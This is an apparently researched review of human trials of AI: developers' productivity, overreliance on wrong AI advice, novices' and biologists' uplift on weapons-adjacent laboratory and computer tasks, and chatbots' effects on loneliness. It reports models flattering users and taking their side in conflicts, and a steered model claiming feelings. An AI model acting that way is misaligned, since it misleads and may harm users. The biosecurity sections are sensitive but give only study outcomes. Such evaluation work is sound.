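People's estimates of how much AI helps them can be badly wrong, though they are much cheaper to collect than measurements. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, found this in early 2025. According to Willison, it recruited 16 experienced developers who worked on their own open-source projects, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), but according to Dubach (2026), the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

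METR (2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and did not find the earlier slowdown. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for 10 returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable, largely because some developers refused to work without AI, and believes the true speed-up is probably larger.

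Developers may still know roughly where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Self-reports in the Trio trial were also right about the direction of the effect, since the group without AI said that it had learned more.

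People's opinion of an assistant also doesn't reliably predict whether they will follow it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 123 students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5 and told them the correct answer after each. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, these students still switched to its answer 61% of the time, although they later rated its reliability only 2.5 out of 7. They had felt unsure about the last question, and about 40% of students would have switched by chance. The 61% rate is still substantially higher, and a survey of trust would not have shown this.

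### Explanations, confidence displays and forced delay

Explanations are the most studied remedy, and they often increase agreement without helping people spot errors. In the used-car experiment, they raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. People accepted more of the correct advice (74.6% with explanations, 69.9% without) but did not correct more of the errors (37.7% and 40.0%, a difference that could be due to chance). *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

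The strongest argument for explanations is that they can give people something to check. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which inconsistencies in an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers, and other work suggesting that reliance depends on whether a person can verify a claim independently. But material that looks checkable can mislead. In the dermatology study, a text on the right disease could seem to support an answer without showing that the answer was correct.

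Some direct evidence supports confidence displays. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other half's (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

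A rating of this kind works only if the other models detect the error. They may detect planted errors more easily than errors in difficult cases that every model tends to get wrong. Agreement between systems is persuasive even when the systems are wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, overreliance rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Participants in Mishra and colleagues' experiment also followed advice more when they saw that the photograph and specification assessments agreed, although agreement in that experiment did not indicate that the advice was correct.

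Forced delay is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by having them wait or give their own answer first. Mishra and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that this reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Their own participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car and still missed more than half of the AI's errors. The delay was far from enough, but the experiment can't show how much it helped because every group had to wait.

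The judge-advisor design likewise forces participants to think, because they give an initial answer before they see any advice. People who see the AI's answer immediately, as they often do at work, may therefore rely on it more than these experiments suggest.

### Why old results expire

People's reliance on a system changes with experience, provided they find out when it is wrong. Across the four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who received the correct answers followed a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, participants followed the accurate assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, so they did not learn to distrust the wrong one. A trial with new users may therefore not accurately predict how the same people will behave after a year, especially in work where people discover mistakes quickly.

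The number of errors that pass also depends on the model's accuracy. In 100 cases it is 100(1 − a)o, which is 12 in the worked example. If a better model is right 98% of the time and people check it so little that 90% of its errors pass, each error is more likely to pass than before, but only 1.8 per 100 cases do. That is an improvement if the remaining errors are ordinary mistakes, but it may not be if they are unusually harmful or if the system is deliberately deceiving its users.

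Better models also make overreliance harder to measure, because they make fewer of the errors needed to observe it. In a trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) counted 120 wrong predictions in 5,264 observations, 12 of which led a pathologist into a harmful error. Estimating an overreliance rate near 60% to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 decisions in which the AI was wrong, even if the decisions are independent. That requires about 1,850 decisions in total with a model that errs in 20% of cases, but about 16,000 with one as accurate as the pathology system. Planting errors in half of the cases reduces the total to about 740, but may make participants more suspicious than they would be of a system that is nearly always right.

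The models are also replaced quickly. The two trials that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to doctors used different versions of it, and OpenAI has since retired the GPT-4.5 model that Jones and colleagues used. An overreliance rate measured with one model applies to its successor only if people respond to both in the same way.

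## Trials of AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons tasks

Overreliance experiments study people who follow bad advice, while research on misuse addresses the worry that an AI system will give useful advice to someone who wants to do harm. Researchers can't ask participants to make a weapon, so they measure how much AI helps with harmless tasks that require some of the same skills.

The standard comparison is between AI plus the internet and the internet alone. If p_AI and p_net are the shares of each group that complete a task, then

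uplift = p_AI − p_net

or, expressed as a ratio, p_AI / p_net. Both groups get the internet because a person without AI can still read papers and watch videos.

A model's benchmark score doesn't measure how much the model helps a novice. Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. But a novice using the same model has to think of the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the work by hand. If novices fail at any of these, or would have succeeded with a search engine, the uplift is close to zero however high the score.

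### The Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI's abilities in synthetic biology, ran the largest public trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the control group. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

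The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which models the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a low-risk virus that cannot replicate on its own. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who scored their samples did not know which group had produced them. Firewalls blocked the control group from using AI tools, including the summaries in search engines, and only four of its members later reported occasional use.

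The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the control group did so. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the control group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
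| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Cell culture showed the largest difference (P = 0.059), and the AI group finished it about six days sooner. The P value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in AI's favour, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The gap was wider among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). However, people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their group, so the attenders in each group may differ in more than their access to AI.

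Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. The model estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio is 0.79, because it also uses results from the other tasks, where the AI group mostly did better. That is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree across tasks. The cloning results give some reason to doubt this, since the AI models often supplied wrong sequences and the AI group did no better.

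The researchers also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them, and the estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is the trial's best evidence that AI was of some use. It is weaker than 21 out of 22 sounds, because people who get ahead at an early step tend to stay ahead at later ones.

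### What 76 people per arm could detect

Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would have given them 90% power. The control group's actual success rate was about a third of what they had assumed, which changed the effects the trial could detect.

By the sample-size rule for success rates, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 22% takes 79 people per arm (the average variance is 0.117 and the difference, δ, is 0.154). So a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of AI only if AI more than tripled the success rate. With a one-sided test, the detectable success rate is slightly lower, about 20%. Detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would have taken about 320 people per arm.

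The researchers' own calculation is consistent with this. They estimated 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%. Detecting even the 13.5-percentage-point gap in cell culture would have required roughly 200 people per arm.

The trial was still informative about large effects. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the group's underlying success rate was plausibly between about 2% and 13%. Mid-2025 models did not enable a substantial share of these novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks, but the trial can't show whether the models had no effect or doubled a very small chance of success.

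### What forecasters had expected

Many specialists had predicted a large effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey, taken before the results were known, of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
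|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate in both columns. They overestimated what beginners could do unaided at least as badly as they overestimated AI, perhaps because people who mastered a technique long ago forget how hard it was to learn. The groups were small, so another survey could rank the forecasters differently.

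Among the 65 forecasters who responded again after seeing the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. A small revision seems right, because the trial ruled out a large effect on one group of people but did not rule out smaller effects.

Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and the median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed. A repeat of the same size could not distinguish that from the 5.2% of 2025, because by the rule this would take about 2,800 people per arm. It could, however, detect the kind of change that would alter policy. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example, which is close to the smallest difference a trial with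 76 people per arm can reliably detect from such a low baseline.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

AI helped much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were right over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet.

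The paper's headline figure is that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as the control group, which is still a big effect.

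Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts without AI 22.2% and novices without AI 5.1%. But the models often did better alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, while novices using such models scored 25.3%. The novices lost some of the value of the models' advice, either by asking for it badly or by overruling it when it was right.

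AI brought no gain on one set, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. Everyone had received the published paper that the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left AI little to add, because elsewhere it may have helped mainly by finding the relevant knowledge. Refusals by some models and an accidental omission from the participants' instructions also affected this set.

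The study's result is less certain than its interval suggests. Ten people supplied the human data for six of the eight task sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. Some of the questions were available online with their answers, and a few participants found them. The set most affected, Humanity's Last Exam, was the one on which novices with AI clearly outscored the models, so the apparent benefit of involving a human may be partly due to the leaked answers. None of this seems enough to produce a threefold difference across so many tasks.

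### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Both studies used roughly the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the contrast. Chance might explain a little of it, but most of the gap is probably real, because the two intervals barely overlap. The low end of the computer-based study's interval implies a ratio of about 2.4, and the interval for the pooled laboratory estimate extends up to 2.6.

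After an AI gives a correct answer, someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the work, which benchmark questions don't test. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia scientist, argues that text-only tests reward plausible descriptions, while bench work exposes instructions that are even slightly wrong about the user's equipment. Its title refers to an incident during the development of *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none.

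The Los Alamos team then asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but the results it reports for the two attempts add up to two. The study showed how people get stuck, but it was too small to give a good estimate of how often AI helps them get unstuck.

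Participants in the Active Site trial seem to have had the same difficulty. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how a skilled person moves or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped.

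Novices also have trouble recognising bad advice. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct answers on cloning, where the model had to analyse sequences and recommend materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but its requests were no more likely to be correct. An expert might have caught the errors. The researchers based these conclusions partly on their own analysis of the conversation transcripts.

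The studies also count success differently, which widens the gap further. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many questions, so help with any of them raised the average. The primary outcome of the laboratory trial required success at three tasks in a row. Only 16% of the AI group succeeded at one of these, cloning, so the completion rate could not have exceeded 16% even if AI had enabled everyone to complete the other two.

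AISI has reported stronger effects. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus than those with only the internet. This result concerns written plans, and it agrees with the computer-based study. AISI also found that novices given AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, their success is evidence of uplift only when compared with the success rate without AI, and experts' sense of which tasks are hard is a poor guide to that rate. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult for beginners, but more than half of their control group managed it.

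### Trials with trained biologists

AI developers run their own trials before releasing a model and publish the results in system cards, which describe the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, reports two trials with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. Both trials used a version of the model without safeguards, and experts graded the documents that participants wrote.

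In one trial, participants had 16 hours over three days to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

| Group | People or runs | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, used by biologists | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview, working alone | 5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, used by biologists | 10 | 6.6 |
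| Claude Opus 4.5, used by biologists (earlier trial, four days) | 10 | 5.6 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. Nobody wrote a protocol that would have worked, and the average number of failures was well above 1.8, Anthropic's threshold for notable capability. As in the study of novices, the model did at least as well alone as with a person.

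With 12 people in one arm and 6 in the other, the standard error of the difference is σ√(1/12 + 1/6), or half a standard deviation. The trial therefore had at least 80% power only for very large effects, of about 1.4 standard deviations or more. It found a significant effect, so the true effect is probably large, but the estimate is likely to exaggerate it. Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using its predecessor, but this may be because they had less time or because of who happened to take part.

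The other trial asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Graders found no plan that was both substantially improved by the model and likely to succeed. All ten participants had the model, so there was no comparison group without it. The trial can therefore show whether any plan met both criteria, but how much the model helped is based on the graders' impressions.

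Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts probe the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which indicates that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts compared the model with what they thought other sources and colleagues could provide. Anthropic defines its baseline as the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much less capable. This keeps the standard the same from one model to the next, but researchers can no longer recruit a control group under 2023 conditions.

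Later cards report a narrower safety margin. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. In its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 and judges that it has not reached CB-2, but calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has since announced *Claude Mythos 5.2*, acknowledging that models of this class could be misused to create dangerous weapons.

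### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about which of these groups matters more. The disagreement is easier to follow with the expected number of extra successful attacks written out as

N × m × Δp

where N is the number of people in a group, m is the share who would attempt an attack, and Δp is how much AI raises an attempt's chance of success.

One reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would try to kill on a mass scale, a country of 300 million people would contain 300 of them, but a group of 200,000 PhD biologists would contain only 0.2 on average. For AI to add as much risk through experts as through everyone else, it would have to raise experts' chance of success 1,500 times as much. Novices are also easier to study, because researchers can recruit them in large numbers with a simple criterion, and random assignment gives similar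 groups.

People who would rather study experts reply that Δp can easily differ by that much. If novices can't complete the work even with AI, Δp is zero and the number of novices doesn't matter. Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited people with graduate degrees, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Trained people can ask precise questions and discard bad answers, so they should benefit from AI earlier, and may have been getting dangerous help for years by the time novices succeed in a trial.

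However, AI may not help experts more in total. The experts who tested Mythos Preview found that it helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this may be an illusion, because people are worst at spotting errors outside their own field. A scientist working in an unfamiliar area could both get more help from AI and be worse at spotting its errors. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, and such people already have the laboratory skills that novices lack.

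For decisions about the newest models, the argument for testing experts seems stronger. MCNAIR, in a review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1, points out that the company already assumes its models can significantly help people with basic training, so its assessment now depends on whether they can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Another trial of novices would not settle that question. MCNAIR asks Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests with outside organisations. Novice trials are still useful for checking the assumption about people with basic training, which matters to anyone weighing the burden of the safeguards that follow from it.

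No public trial seems to have measured how AI affects experts' laboratory work. METR says this is hard because expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts' performance also varies far more than beginners', which increases the standard deviation (σ) and therefore the sample size needed.

A crossover design would reduce the effect of variation between experts. Each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, in random order, and serves as their own control. If the correlation between a person's two results is ρ, the total number of people needed falls from about 32/d² to about 16(1 − ρ)/d². For an effect of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) and ρ = 0.7, the trial needs about 19 people instead of 128. This reduction depends on the two tasks being equally difficult, and on experts who use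 AI first not applying what they learned from it to the second task.

### Chemical weapons tasks

There is very little evidence from people on chemical tasks. Anthropic had two experts in chemical weapons defence probe Mythos Preview. It reports that their qualitative findings matched those of the biologists, and describes no controlled trial. Two specialists can spot alarming answers without being able to show how much further anyone would get with the model than without it.

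The biology trials don't measure how much a model helps someone make a chemical agent, which takes different skills and materials. A model that gives poor advice on cloning may give good advice on chemistry, or the reverse. Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the practical skills its method could cover in future. Until someone runs such a trial, statements about a model's "chemical and biological" uplift rest almost entirely on evidence from biology.

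### Design choices that bias the estimate

Uplift is the difference in success between people with AI and people without it. A flaw that lowers everyone's success biases uplift only if it affects one group more than the other.

When a model refuses to answer, a trial underestimates how useful it would be to someone who gets around its safeguards. Hong and colleagues avoided this by switching the classifiers off, and Anthropic by removing its model's safeguards. Their results estimate the danger if safeguards fail, or if someone retrains a freely downloadable model of similar ability to comply. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. They conclude that the safeguards barely hinder misuse, but this goes further than their evidence because participants were answering test questions, which a filter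 may be less likely to block than an attacker's requests.

Trials can underestimate how much AI helps when participants use it badly. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of training in how to use the models, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although they could have photographed their cells and asked what was wrong. More training might therefore raise uplift, but the trial gives this little support, since neither heavier use of AI nor more uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. However, people who were struggling may have turned to AI more often, which would hide a benefit.

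**Stand-in tasks.** The Los Alamos team argues that a stand-in task has to be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong, and that it should resemble the attacker's work. It should also have stages that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, with results that don't depend on an observer's opinion. Active Site's virus met the safety requirement, but it is generally simpler to make than a dangerous one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so participants' success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. It is harder to judge whether the trial overstates or understates how much AI helps. AI may be most helpful with common procedures that many websites describe, in which case harmless tasks exaggerate its value for rare ones. It may also be good at the planning that the trial left out, in which case the trial understates its value.

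The Los Alamos researchers also want tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a task that most people can do without AI leaves little room for improvement. The Active Site trial shows that a task can be too hard. Only 6.6% of its control group succeeded, which gave the trial a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. If half the control group had succeeded, a trial of the same size would have had about a two-in-three chance. A moderately difficult task, or a series of intermediate milestones, gives more information than a task that almost nobody can complete.

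Participants in the Active Site trial earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers. A determined attacker would try harder. More effort would raise success both with and without AI, and it might even reduce uplift if persistent people can find without AI what others find only with it.

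A short trial can make a gain in speed look like a gain in ability, because the faster group finishes before the deadline and the slower one does not. If the deadline is too tight for both groups, almost no one finishes and the trial shows no effect. The eight-week limit may have made a gain in speed look like a gain in ability for cell culture, and may have hidden an effect on the core sequence.

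Active Site barred participants from posting on forums or contacting anyone outside the trial. An attacker could do both, and someone without AI would presumably rely more on human advice, so this restriction probably makes AI look more useful than it would be in practice. The Los Alamos trial had the opposite bias because the researchers helped anyone who was stuck, which may have let some of the control group overcome obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them.

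METR fairly concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect, so a small measured uplift should not settle a safety decision on its own.

### Trials with 2026 models

No public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with models released in 2026. The delay is not surprising, since the Active Site trial, the only large one, took four people more than a year to set up and run. The models it tested are now several generations old. The expert trials in system cards are more recent but assess only written plans.

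New public money is going mainly to defence against biological threats. In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster, according to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The announcement does not list uplift trials, which fit more naturally with AISI, whose chemical and biological team studies misuse and includes behavioural scientists. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that AISI is to receive £120 million in extra funding under the same package. The government has not said how much of that will pay for studies with people.

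## Studies of psychological harm to users

A chatbot can harm the person using it even if nobody intends to misuse it. Many users may gradually become a little lonelier, come to depend on a chatbot emotionally or spend less time with other people. A very small number may develop delusions that a chatbot encourages, or hurt themselves after talking with one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish mild, common harm, in which heavy use crowds out healthier activities, from rare, severe harm, in which people keep using AI even though it damages their health or livelihood.

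Researchers need different methods to study loneliness and delusions. Every participant in a trial has a loneliness score, so researchers can detect a small average change with a few thousand people. But hardly anyone in the same trial will have a psychotic episode, so the trial provides almost no information about delusions.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, with 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, for a total of nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

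The paper's October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Some press coverage published after the revision gives a different impression. For example, 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* quotes the paper's statement that some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", which the revised results don't support.

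Each of the three ways of interacting had about 327 people. By the rule n ≈ 16/d², comparing any two has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or a smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. Large differences between text and voice are therefore unlikely, but small ones remain possible.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If all nine versions had made people equally lonely, comparing the versions would not have shown it. A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the chatbots caused a change, since loneliness also changes for other reasons.

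### Why heavier use is weak evidence of harm

Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes does not establish that heavy use caused them. Loneliness may have led to heavier use as well as resulting from it. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, Fang warns against concluding that more use necessarily has negative consequences.

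Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't fully solve this. Suppose everyone starts out equally lonely and the chatbot has no effect on anyone. During the month, some people go through a break-up or a similar setback, which raises their loneliness by 10 points on a 100-point scale and leads them to talk to the chatbot more. If half of the heavy users and a tenth of the light users have such a setback, average loneliness rises by 5 points among heavy users and 1 point among light users, so heavy users end the month 4 points lonelier than light users.

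People who choose to use a chatbot more can also have better outcomes. In an exploratory analysis of a week-long study, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that loneliness fell more among participants who sent more messages (P = 0.046). This may be because people who felt better after talking to the chatbot kept writing.

Surveys that question people only once provide even weaker evidence. MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds* describes a survey of 20,847 American adults in which people who used chatbots daily for personal reasons were more likely to have at least moderate symptoms of depression. Such a survey can't establish whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

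### Trials with a group that doesn't use the chatbot

To find out whether chatbot use causes harm, researchers have to assign it at random. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. But with about 91 people per group, the trial had an 80% or better chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 0.42 standard deviations.

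Guingrich and Graziano did find that people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They suggest this may be a cause for concern. But they measured impact as the distance between a person's rating and the neutral score of 4, so someone who thought Replika had greatly helped their friendships counts the same as someone who thought it had greatly harmed them. They also couldn't randomly assign people to see the chatbot as human, so this link has the same weakness as the link with heavy use.

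The activity researchers give the control group can change the conclusion. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's trial, which assigned 296 first-semester students to text a random fellow student, chat with a supportive chatbot or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media. Without the journal group, the researchers might have credited the chatbot with the 2% drop.

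Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger trial in France. They asked a random half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group found the conversations pleasant. Asking users whether they enjoy talking to a chatbot would therefore have missed the harm.

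In their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers committed to comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions. This keeps the groups comparable, but it estimates the effect of being asked to talk to an AI, which is usually smaller than the effect of doing so. If the request affects people only through the conversations, then

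effect of the conversations = effect of the request / increase in the share of people who have them

For example, if the request raises loneliness by 0.05 standard deviations and raises the share of people having daily conversations from 10% to 60%, the conversations raise loneliness by 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 standard deviations among people who had them because of the request.

The French trial is the best evidence so far that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier. But it is a working paper, and a trial this large can detect very small effects. The researchers had planned for 8,000 people to finish, which would have let them detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own outcomes.

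It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the AI. The plan lists rumination as a possible mechanism, in which daily conversations about personal matters keep people's attention on their problems. Writing about the same problems in a diary might have a similar effect, and the control group had no such task. The plan also suggests that an AI tool may reinforce a grievance by taking the user's side in a conflict. This would be a harm of sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The researchers did not see the conversations, so they could only ask participants whether the AI had seemed biased towards their viewpoint. A direct test would randomly assign how much the model flatters people.

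### Changing how warm a model is

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and AISI, ran a trial of this kind, although they varied how much a model tried to build a relationship with the user, not how much it flattered them. They used a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. If h is the model's activations and v is the steering vector, the changed activations are

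h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ controls how strongly the model's behaviour is changed, and in which direction. At λ = 1 the model was warm, made jokes and claimed to have feelings. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. Adjusting λ gives finer control than written instructions, and participants can't easily talk the model out of its assigned behaviour.

The trial randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

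Warmer models made people more attached than colder ones did, raising sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points on a 100-point scale and desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points. Attachment peaked at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5, and the researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. At the end of the study, 44% of people chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, but the average difference between warmer and colder models on this behavioural measure was not significant.

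The added warmth had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make all but very small average harms or benefits over a month unlikely. Personal conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones (by 0.06 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 0.11), which is consistent with the topic having caused some of the harm in the French trial.

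Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations deprived people of a benefit rather than harming them directly. They compared the participants with 1,506 others who had talked to the AI only once. People who had discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than those who had done so once, but there was no such difference for personal conversations. This evidence is weak because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. The paper also reports the benefit of political conversations as 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25. The estimate should be near the middle of the interval, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

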